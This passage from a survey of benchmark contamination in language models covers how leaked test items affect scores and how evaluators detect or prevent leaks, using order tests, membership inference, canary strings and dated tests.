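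A model also needs some ability before it can benefit from leaked test items. Kocyigit and colleagues planted translations from three languages otherwise absent from the training data, including Yoruba and Wolof. Even with 100 copies, the larger model scored below 2 BLEU. Among the languages it knew, it gained more when translating from English than into English, although its English was better. The leak helped most where the model had the basic skill but plenty of room to improve.

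Bordt and colleagues measured the effect on a mix of seven multiple-choice tests. They trained some of their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla" ratio, named after the DeepMind model that popularized it as the best use of a fixed computing budget. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52% of the questions that were not in its training data, 68% of those planted four times and 95% of those planted 144 times. When models of different sizes trained on the same 7 billion tokens, planting questions four times raised accuracy by 5 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

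More training data reduces the effect of planted copies. A 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points from 12 copies when trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but nothing measurable at 15 times that amount. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the pattern with 8-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger corpus, while in the smaller one a single copy raised accuracy on three tests. The number of copies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the model and the corpus.

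One exception is a result from Jiang and colleagues, who found that scores on three tests rose with the number of copies up to about ten and then fell. At 20 copies, some scores were below the clean model's. Kocyigit and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall for a few language pairs, but their average kept rising. The most likely explanation is that Jiang's models were too weak for the tests. They scored 23% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so small rises and falls there may be noise.

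### Answers that the model must write out

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to assign the correct option a higher probability than the others, but in MATH, a set of competition problems, it must write out the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues planted the 5,000 MATH test problems, with solutions, in training data up to 3,162 times. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

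The test contains about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. By comparison, all the material planted in the Hubble models, including books and biographies, made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The threshold of 100 copies is therefore weak evidence about other models.

A single copy did have an effect, though it did not show in the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is higher the less probable the model finds the next token of the reference solution. For each number of copies, they fitted a curve to models of different sizes:

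loss = E + C₀·C^(−α)

C is the computation used in training, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean models E was 3.59, and almost every model trained with even one copy had a lower loss than that. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that adding one copy can reduce loss more than infinite computation would. This holds only if a curve fitted to very small models still applies at any amount of computation, but the drop in loss was measured directly. The drop is also another case of memorization without exploitation.

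The length of the answers helps to explain the difference. If a model reproduces each token of a memorized solution with 99% probability, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Later tokens are usually easier, because the earlier ones narrow down what can follow. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t is roughly F + A·t^(−β), where F is a floor and β sets how quickly the loss falls towards it. Adding up the losses gives the probability of reproducing a whole solution of T tokens:

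P(T) ≈ exp( −F(T − 1) − A(T^(1−β) − 1)/(1 − β) )

If F is clearly above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length. If F is near zero and β is below 1, it still approaches zero, but more slowly. If F is near zero and β is above 1, it levels off at exp(−A/(β − 1)), so the model can reproduce even very long solutions. This happened only with heavy contamination.

Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, matters for the same reason. At temperature 0, the model takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it can depart from the memorized text at any step. Scores held steady up to a temperature of 0.56. At temperature 1, they fell by a factor of up to 40 for the most contaminated models and about 2 for models with ten copies or fewer. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and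 nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues overstate the case for models people actually use when they call high temperature a "truth serum" for contamination. Their models could solve almost none of the problems without the leak, so they failed once they strayed from the memorized text. A more capable model might still work out the answer, in which case its score would fall much less.

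### Forgetting

Training on new text can erase the effect of a leak. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model and continued with clean data. After a further five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions that had not been planted. They also planted four tests, four times each, partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of the gain disappeared within the next 13% of the remaining training. Part of the effect remained when the small model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens rather than on new text.

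Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step, explains part of the forgetting. Each later step multiplies the direct contribution of an earlier update by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate (the size of each step) and λ is the strength of the decay. With γλ = 0.00003, about 5% of that contribution is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this, and they could forget even without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues estimate from published training settings that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and that Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, had forgotten the first 10%. Nobody has tested those estimates by planting items in models of Llama's size.

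Developers shuffle their training data, so leaked items seldom all appear early in training. In both Bordt's and Kocyigit's experiments, copies had the largest lasting effect when they were spread throughout training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread copies this way while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Four copies still added about one point, and 144 copies added 19 points.

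Models are also less likely to forget test items that leak late in training. In the Hubble experiments, a model no longer showed memorization of items planted only in the first quarter of training, while items planted in the last quarter left the strongest trace. The same applies to leaks during fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding three copies of six tests to the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its average score by 10.8 points over a model fine-tuned on clean data.

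Magar and Schwartz found the opposite pattern, in which BERT exploited examples planted early in training most and those planted late not at all. Their main runs used only 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, which left little time for forgetting. They also lowered the learning rate steadily, so late examples changed the weights very little. With a constant learning rate, late planting had more effect.

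The effect of contamination may return with fine-tuning after it seems to have faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave models of 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining, with five copies of GSM8K and MBPP planted in the first 2 billion. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models had almost no lead over the clean ones. They then fine-tuned both groups on the tests' official training sets, which contained no test items, and the lead returned, at more than two points for every model except the smallest.

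Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also brought back the contaminated models' lead, which reached four points for the smallest model. After this training, the contaminated models did better on two other tests too, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign of more general skill. The HumanEval result is better evidence for that, because GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K problems, and having seen the planted originals could help a model solve them. All these leads are small, and the error bars don't include the variation between training runs.

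Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning could instead reduce the effect of a leak. For models trained on more than ten copies of MATH, fine-tuning on its training set increased test loss, apparently because it overwrote memorized solutions. With fewer than ten copies, fine-tuning reduced the loss. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Kocyigit and Yildirim planted only five copies. They also measured correct answers rather than loss, in models that could already solve some of the problems.

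### Near-duplicates and similar items

In several experiments, a small change to a test item removed the benefit of having trained on it. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, no model scored above 0.04%, even after training on 316 copies of the originals. Wei and colleagues planted paraphrases of MMLU questions, and the model could not answer the original versions. They also planted WinoGrande, a test of common sense, in multiple-choice form and tested it in fill-in-the-blank form. Accuracy fell as the number of planted copies increased.

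Yang, Chiang and colleagues matched GPT-4's scores by training a much smaller model on reworded test items, which overlap searches miss. Spiesberger and colleagues later asked whether training on such items also improves accuracy on the rest of the test. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on exact or rewritten copies of half the items in a test, along with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then measured accuracy on both halves and on a related test. One of the tests, MuSR, consists of reasoning problems told as stories.

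| Test and planted text | Accuracy before | Planted half | Unplanted half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, rewritten | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
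| MBPP, rewritten | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on stories it had never seen in any form. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the whole benchmark but not at related tests. Training on texts that were close to MuSR items in embedding space but were not duplicates produced no such gain.

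The evidence that the skill doesn't extend beyond the benchmark is weaker. The related test for MuSR was so hard that the model scored little better than guessing, so it could have improved at such reasoning without scoring higher. For MBPP, training on rewritten items raised the score on the related test, HumanEval, by almost 12 points, which looks like real improvement in programming. Some of the MuSR gain may also come from Claude's worked solutions, since solutions from a better teacher model increased it further.

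Spiesberger and colleagues then tried a dose closer to their estimate for Olmo's training data, in which about four in 10,000 examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, including four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR stories. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 stories than models fine-tuned on clean data. For Olmo, more than half of that difference arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The dose is also high for MuSR, because it is based on short Python exercises, which are very common, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

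Experiments that found no benefit from changed items mostly planted plain text during pretraining, in models that could barely do the task. Those that found a large benefit fine-tuned models that could already do much of the task. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement. Commercial models are closer to the second group because they are capable and heavily fine-tuned.

### From planted items to natural leaks

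Commercial models are also much larger than the models in these experiments. The largest pretraining experiments trained 8-billion-parameter models on at most 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Larger models memorize from fewer copies, but longer training makes models forget more, so the measured effects don't necessarily carry over to deployed models. Most experiments also use a single training run per condition because repeating them is too expensive.

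Natural leaks differ from planted ones in another way: nobody chooses them at random. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used the Hubble models to simulate the consequences. If leaked items are as hard as the rest, an evaluator can recover the clean score by leaving them out. If the hardest items leaked, the remaining ones are too easy and the score stays too high. The evaluator then also has to estimate how the model would have done on the leaked items. For each item i, let pᵢ be the probability that it leaked, qᵢ the probability that a clean model would answer it correctly, and yᵢ the observed result, 1 or 0. The corrected score is the average over all items of

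pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ

A correct answer to an item with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 then counts as 0.37 instead of 1.

They propose that developers estimate p by planting a few test items at random in their own training data and checking how strongly the model reacts to them. Ten items were enough to calibrate simple methods. These methods were almost perfect for items planted 64 times or more, but could barely distinguish items planted once from items the model had never seen. Because developers would have to plant the items before training, outsiders cannot use this approach to check a finished model.

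## Testing for contamination when the training data is secret, from 2023

Searching training data for test items requires access to the data, and by 2023 the companies behind the best-known chatbots were keeping theirs secret. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, argued that researchers should measure contamination anyway, for each benchmark and each model. They worried more about research that relied on inflated scores than about the scores themselves. A scientist who tests a hypothesis on a contaminated model may publish a wrong conclusion, and others may then discard a correct one.

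Sainz and colleagues distinguish three levels of contamination. In guideline contamination, the model has seen the instructions given to the people who labeled the data. The instructions often contain worked examples, and many are online even when the dataset itself requires a license. In raw text contamination, the model has seen the unlabeled texts, such as the Wikipedia articles behind a reading test. In annotation contamination, it has seen the labels. If test labels leaked, the experiment is invalid. If only training or validation labels leaked, comparisons with models trained on the same labels are still fair, but nobody can claim that the model does the task without examples. Sainz and colleagues also warn that a test can leak when researchers enter it into a chatbot to evaluate it, because the company may retrain the chatbot on what users type.

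The paper calls for automatic detection methods, a public registry of cases, routine checks by authors, and peer reviewers who look for contamination and flag affected papers. The same researchers had already started a registry, the LM Contamination Index, and they pointed readers to a first workshop on the subject. Many detection methods followed. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) count more than 50 up to early 2025, including those that search known training data, and sort them by the access they require. White-box methods need the model's weights, gray-box methods the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and black-box methods only the text it writes, which is all that most commercial models provide.

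### Asking the model to finish a test item

The obvious black-box test is to ask the model to reproduce the data. Sainz and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the first items in the training set of CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences with the names of people, places and organizations marked. ChatGPT reproduced the opening lines with their labels. Two coding models, WizardCoder and GitHub Copilot, did the same.

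Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, made the request more specific by naming the dataset and split, giving the model the first part of an item with its label, and asking it to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. In one item from WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the first part describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." GPT-4 added "The cat waited at the top", which matched the dataset exactly. When the prompt left out the dataset's name, GPT-4 wrote a longer, different sentence. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because WNLI items typically replace a pronoun with a noun, and a model that has learned this pattern could produce the sentence without having seen the item.

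Golchin and Surdeanu have a model complete ten random items from each split and call the split contaminated if GPT-4, acting as judge, finds one exact match or two near matches. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 14 splits of seven datasets and report accuracies of 93% and 100%, respectively. Accuracy here means agreement with two human experts who judged the same completions by the same rule, so it measures how well GPT-4 recognizes a match, not how often a match means that the model trained on the data. Better evidence comes from data the models were known to have trained on. After fine-tuning on parts of three training sets, GPT-3.5 reproduced at least one item from each, and GPT-4 produced near-copies from the GSM8K training set, which OpenAI had disclosed using. The study did not run the same check on datasets known to be absent from the training data, so the method's false positive rate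 is unknown.

The test can miss contamination for at least two reasons. When Golchin and Surdeanu tried the simpler request for a dataset's first items, GPT-4 supplied no actual items from any of the 14 splits, probably because of filters against reproducing copyrighted text. A sample of ten items can also miss a leak by chance. If a fifth of a split leaked and the model can recite half of the leaked items, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of ten random items yields an exact copy.

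### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that does not depend on recitation. The test needs the probability that the model assigns to a given text, so Ravaut and colleagues would call it gray-box, despite the paper's title.

The items of most tests could stand in any order. A model that never saw the test file has no reason to prefer the order its authors happened to publish, while a model trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. The evaluator joins the items in their published order, computes the probability of the whole text, and does the same for m random shuffles. If b of the shuffles are more probable than the original, then

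p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

For a clean model, the original order is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 orders. With 99 shuffles, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable, so p = 0.01 if all 99 are less probable than the original. If four shuffles are more probable than the original, p = 0.05. The added 1 counts the original order. Without it, p could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

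This version can never give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), and each extra shuffle means running the model on the entire file again. The published order also has to beat nearly every shuffle, even though models have preferences of their own, such as for orders that put similar items side by side. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version, which cuts the file into, say, 50 shards of neighboring items and computes for each shard

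sᵢ = log P(published order) − average of log P(shuffled orders)

A t-test, a standard test for averages, then checks whether the mean of the sᵢ is above zero. The test can detect a small advantage if it recurs across the shards.

The method was tested on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of mostly Wikipedia text. Ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 items each were planted in the training data. The p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰ for the seven test sets planted ten or more times, but between 0.16 and 0.48 for the three planted once, so the method missed those three. In further runs, it began to detect test sets at about four copies.

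Oren and colleagues then checked Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL against eight public benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of easy school science questions. They report 38 p-values, including those for the control model, and the usual correction for that many tests divides 0.05 by 38, which gives a cutoff of 0.0013. Mistral's result falls just below this, and they treat it as borderline.

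The guarantee against false positives holds only if the published order is arbitrary. MMLU consists of 57 separate files, and the test flagged 14 of them for GPT-2 models, which are older than MMLU, or for a model trained only on biomedical papers. Oren and colleagues suspect that the questions in those 14 files are not in random order, and excluded the files. Benchmark authors could prevent this problem by shuffling the items before publication and announcing that they did. The test also misses contamination if the developer shuffled the items before training, or if the model saw them reworded or one at a time on different web pages, because the model then could not learn the published order.

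### Membership inference

Membership inference asks whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest method looks at the loss, on the theory that a text the model finds unusually probable may be one it has seen. Some texts are easy for any model, so other methods adjust for difficulty. One subtracts the loss of a second model, and another divides by the size of the text after compression. A third, Min-K%, looks only at the k% of tokens that the model found least probable. If M is the set of those tokens,

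score = −(1/|M|) · Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens in M

An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model rates as very unlikely, and a memorized text should contain fewer, so a low score for unlikely words suggests that the text was in the training data.

The usual measure of accuracy is AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random member (a text from the training data) above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Duan, Suri and colleagues (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024) tested five methods on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Membership was known because Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public corpus with separate training and test sets. On the Pile as a whole, the best method reached 0.558 for the largest model. GitHub code was the only source on which any method exceeded 0.6.

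Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Developers train on enormous corpora and show the model most texts only about once, which leaves a faint trace. Non-members also overlap with members. On average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in the Wikipedia articles held out of training also occurred in the training data. When the researchers changed a few tokens in a member, the methods classified it as a non-member, often with more confidence than they did a real non-member. A lightly edited test item would therefore appear uncontaminated.

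More computing power helps somewhat. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models to compare with the target model. Their method worked on models of up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider would struggle to use it on a commercial model because the reference models should have training data similar to the target's.

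Pooling many texts takes fewer resources. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on language models, but only on many documents together. The arithmetic supports this. If scores follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 0.55 means that the averages for members and non-members differ by 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little to judge a single item. With 1,000 independent items in each group, the difference between the group averages is 0.18 × √(1000/2), or about four standard errors, which would very rarely happen by chance. Pooling amplifies any other difference between the two groups in the same way.

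### Tests that detected dates and topics

Much of the earlier evidence for membership tests came from texts that could be sorted into members and non-members without the model. Researchers who did not know a model's training data had collected texts that were probably in it, such as old Wikipedia pages, and texts that could not be, such as pages written after the model's release. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight such collections in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. For each, they built a "blind" classifier that sorted the texts without consulting the model, and it beat the best published membership test every time.

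WikiMIA, a popular collection, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, the best published method identified 43.2% of the members. A rule that only checked whether the latest date in the text fell before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier based on which words occurred identified 94.7%.

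Narrowing the time gap did not remove the problem. One collection compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used for submissions to a computer vision conference. On this collection, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best membership test identified 2.5% of members and the blind classifier identified 2.7%.

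Das and colleagues conclude that such evaluations reveal nothing about membership. Strictly, if a blind classifier outperforms a method, that shows only that the method could have earned its score without detecting membership. The method might still detect it to some extent. Duan and colleagues' results suggest that the membership signal is small, because the same kinds of methods fell to near chance when members and non-members came from the same source and period.

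### CoDeC: adding an example from the same dataset

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a gray-box method called CoDeC that tests a whole dataset. It measures the average log probability of an item's tokens, then puts another random item from the same dataset in front of it and measures again. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item usually helps, because it reveals the format, style and vocabulary. If the model trained on the dataset, the extra item adds little and can disrupt a memorized sequence. With Δ(x) for the change in the log probability of item x, the score is

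S = (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / (number of items)

Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, a score below 60% as no evidence, and anything in between as ambiguous. A hundred items are enough for a stable estimate.

On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for the loss and 78.5% for Min-K%. These AUCs are for whole datasets, so they are not comparable with the figures for single texts. All the unseen datasets appeared after the models' training data, and many were benchmarks, while the training datasets were mostly large collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub code. An extra item helps less when a dataset is very varied, which could account for some of the separation, but the researchers found that variety explained only part of it. They also fine-tuned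 models on datasets, and the scores rose above 90%. That is better evidence because the dataset stayed the same, but fine-tuning on one dataset exposes a model to it far more than a leak in pretraining would.

A high CoDeC score means that a model has learned the kind of data being scored, not necessarily that those exact items were in its training data. It could have learned from the test's official training set or from synthetic imitations. While OLMo 7B was being trained, scores for its training datasets had almost reached their final level after about 2% of the run, when the model had probably not yet seen most of the items being scored. Fine-tuning a Pythia model on part of MMLU also produced high scores on MMLU questions it had not seen. Learning from similar data still matters to an evaluator, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of a benchmark can raise a model's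 test score on the other half.

The method fails on some models and datasets. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat and reasoning had left it poor at predicting ordinary text. A dataset of near-identical items gets a low score whether or not the model trained on it. Adding labels such as "Question:" that were absent in training can also lower the score of a contaminated dataset.

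### Excess separability

*Excess Separability* (Braun, August 2026) builds the blind classifier into the test. The method is white-box and uses activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a text. A probe, here a simple linear classifier, learns to tell the suspect test items from reference items that the model has not seen. Before anyone looks at the probe's result, the blind classifier tries to do the same from the wording and other features that do not depend on the suspect model. If it succeeds, the two sets can be told apart without the model, and the method gives no verdict. This happened on WikiMIA, where the blind classifier was right about 86% of the time.

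Even well-matched sets differ slightly in wording, and a probe can pick up such differences better in some layers than in others. To measure this effect, Braun divides half of the reference items into two groups that differ in wording about as much as the suspect and reference sets do. The model has seen neither group, so only the wording can separate them. Let Aₗ be the probe's accuracy at layer l for suspect against reference items, and Bₗ its accuracy for the two reference groups. The test statistic is

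T = Σ wₗ(Aₗ − Bₗ), with weights wₗ that add up to zero

An advantage that is the same in every layer cancels out, so T responds only to a change in the pattern across layers. Braun compares T with its values after randomly reassigning the labels "suspect" and "reference". The probe reads the activations at the end of the question, before the answer. If it read them later, it might detect that the model can identify the correct answer, which can have causes other than contamination.

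So far the method has not detected any contamination. Braun ran it on two of the models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, one with 7 copies of randomly chosen PIQA items and the other with 50. One of four runs gave p = 0.0075, unexpectedly on the model with 7 copies. But the correction Bₗ depends on how the reference items happen to be split into two groups, and this made T vary more than the random relabeling did. When Braun accounted for this variation, p rose to 0.0745. Braun's controls guard against differences in date and topic, but the method misses heavy contamination that the simpler order test finds easily. For PIQA planted 50 times, the order test had returned a p-value too small for the computer to represent.

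### What a positive or negative result allows an evaluator to say

If an order test is positive, the model very probably trained on the published file, provided the file's order was arbitrary. If the model completes a long, distinctive passage word for word, it very probably trained on that passage. A high CoDeC score is evidence only that the model is familiar with the benchmark or something close to it. A membership test is not evidence of training until the evaluator has shown that a blind classifier cannot separate the two sets. None of these results shows that the model's score is too high, or by how much. Magar and Schwartz found models that had memorized labels but barely benefited.

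A p-value is also not the probability that the model is clean. Suppose that one in ten pairs of model and benchmark is contaminated, and that a test catches half of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. Among 1,000 pairs, it flags 50 contaminated and 45 clean ones, so only 53% of the flagged pairs are contaminated. Of the 905 pairs it passes, 50 are contaminated, so a negative result lowers the risk from 10% to 5.5%.

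Evaluators should therefore report a negative result together with what the test could have detected. For the order test, they might report "no sign of four or more copies of the file in its published order". That threshold comes from one small model and a corpus of 20 billion tokens. A negative result also does not rule out paraphrases, which can inflate a score too.

Test authors can make contamination much easier to detect if they prepare the test file before publishing it. *DyePack* (2025) describes a way to plant special items in the file, with target answers chosen at random. A model trained on the file tends to give those answers, and an evaluator can detect this from its text output alone. Because the targets are random, the evaluator can calculate the false positive rate exactly. With eight planted items, each with a target drawn from ten equally likely options, a model that had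 never seen the file would have a 1 in 100 million chance of matching all eight.

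## Private, dated and rewritten tests, from 2023

DyePack plants special items in a test file, but these reveal a leak only after a model has trained on the file. Test authors can also try to keep the test out of training data, or continually write new questions that no existing model can have seen. Neither approach requires access to anyone's training data, but most of these controls work only if model developers and other researchers cooperate.

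### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that authors put in every file of a test. A developer can delete every training document that contains the code, without needing a copy of the test. The practice began with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the codes in many later benchmarks contain the BIG-bench one, so filtering for that code also removes those benchmarks. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, has the code in every question.

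The code can also reveal a leak. Nobody writes it by chance, so a model that can recite it must have trained on a document that contains it. The LessWrong post lists five models that have recited it: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. But a model could have learned the code from blog posts about evaluation, which also contain it, so another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, goes too far in concluding that Google likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The evidence against GPT-4 is more direct. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test of 19 BIG-bench tasks in which the base model recalled large portions of the code for at least four of them.

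Filtering is voluntary. Google searches its training data for benchmark questions instead of canary strings. In the comments on the LessWrong post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method because it also catches copies without the string. But a canary filter catches marked documents that a search for questions would miss, such as a blog post that discusses a test without quoting its questions, and the same commenter would use both methods.

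Anyone who copies a test can also strip out the code, as Turner points out in *We built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers*. Turner also reports that Anthropic found that about 250,000 transcripts from one of its safety experiments had entered Claude 4's pretraining data from the public web. An early version of the model hallucinated details from the experiment's fictional scenarios. Anthropic has since promised to put canary strings in such transcripts.

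### Encrypted files and private answers

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that test creators encrypt a test before uploading it and publish the password next to it. The aim is to keep the test from programs that collect web pages automatically, which don't look for passwords. A password-protected zip file is enough, but compression without a password isn't, because some of these programs unpack compressed files.

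One careless user can undo this by posting an unencrypted copy. Jacovi and colleagues therefore recommend a "no derivatives" license, which forbids distributing altered versions. They concede that a decrypted copy may not legally count as an altered version, and see the license mainly as a way to tell well-meaning users what the test's creators want. All their proposals assume that developers want clean tests and will not cheat.

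An older control is to publish the questions but keep the answers on a server, which returns only a score. Anyone can still collect the questions and answer them, perhaps without knowing that they belong to a test, and developers can submit repeatedly and tune their systems to the scores. Servers also cost money to run, and researchers often bypass them. For five randomly chosen datasets with such servers, Jacovi and colleagues found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had reported scores on the public development set instead of submitting results to the server.

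Authors can also keep the questions private, but to test a commercial model they must send the questions to the company that runs it. If the company trains on what users send, the first evaluation spoils the test for its next model. Researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing models through web interfaces, according to a 2024 estimate cited in *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026). Jacovi and colleagues urged researchers to refuse to evaluate any model whose provider would not exclude test data from training. Many providers now offer terms that exclude it, and *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, uses those terms wherever they are available.

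Some authors also keep a reserve of questions that they never send to any model. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) describes a reserve of 76 items. If a later model scores much higher on the questions already in use than on the reserve, the used questions have probably leaked. At an accuracy near 60%, however, the score on 76 items has a standard error of 5.6 points, so this check would miss any leak that raises scores by less than about 11 points.

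A private test also requires readers to trust its authors, who could change the questions after seeing the results. *MedPhysBench* published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the identifiers and numbers of its 1,200 test items. If the items are released, anyone can recompute the hash and check that they haven't changed. A program generates the items from a secret key, and if they leak, a new key produces a new set.

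### GSM1k: a new test that imitates an old one

A private test can also reveal whether models have overfitted to a public one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this with GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. The researchers, who worked at the data company Scale AI, had people write new problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to match the number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every review. The researchers selected 1,205 of these with answers about as large as those in GSM8K and called the resulting test GSM1k.

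Models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of early 2024 scored about the same on both tests. Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A drop like this does not by itself prove contamination, because the new test may simply be harder. That was how Recht and colleagues explained the lower scores on their new ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues checked for it in three ways:

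- They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. People picked out the new problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which they treated as free of GSM8K because of their age, and found little difference between the two sets.

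The timing test could have missed a difference of around 10%, because it involved few people and they varied a lot. The two old models solve very few problems of this kind, so their scores would differ little even if one test were harder. The comparison between newer models is more convincing. A harder test should lower the scores of all models with similar ability, but among models that did about equally well on GSM8K, some did much worse on GSM1k while others, including several Claude models, did slightly better.

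Leaked problems probably caused some of the overfitting. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops in score, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. That leaves most of the variation unexplained. Developers can also overfit to GSM8K by training on similar problems or by choosing the model version that scores best on it.

The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. In the second case, a leak could have raised their scores only slightly. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for only one of its models.

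### LiveCodeBench and LiveBench

Authors don't need to keep a question secret if they write it after a model's cutoff, the date its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* applies this rule, also used in splits by date, to programming. It collects problems and their publication dates from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, so evaluators can limit each model's test to problems published after its cutoff. By August 2024 it had more than 600 problems, and its developers had tested over 50 models.

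Dates also let evaluators compare a model's accuracy on problems published before and after its training cutoff. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which accuracy was sharply lower on Codeforces problems published after the cutoff. Among earlier problems, accuracy rose with the number of times a problem appeared on GitHub. This correlation is weaker evidence of contamination, because more people solve and post easy problems.

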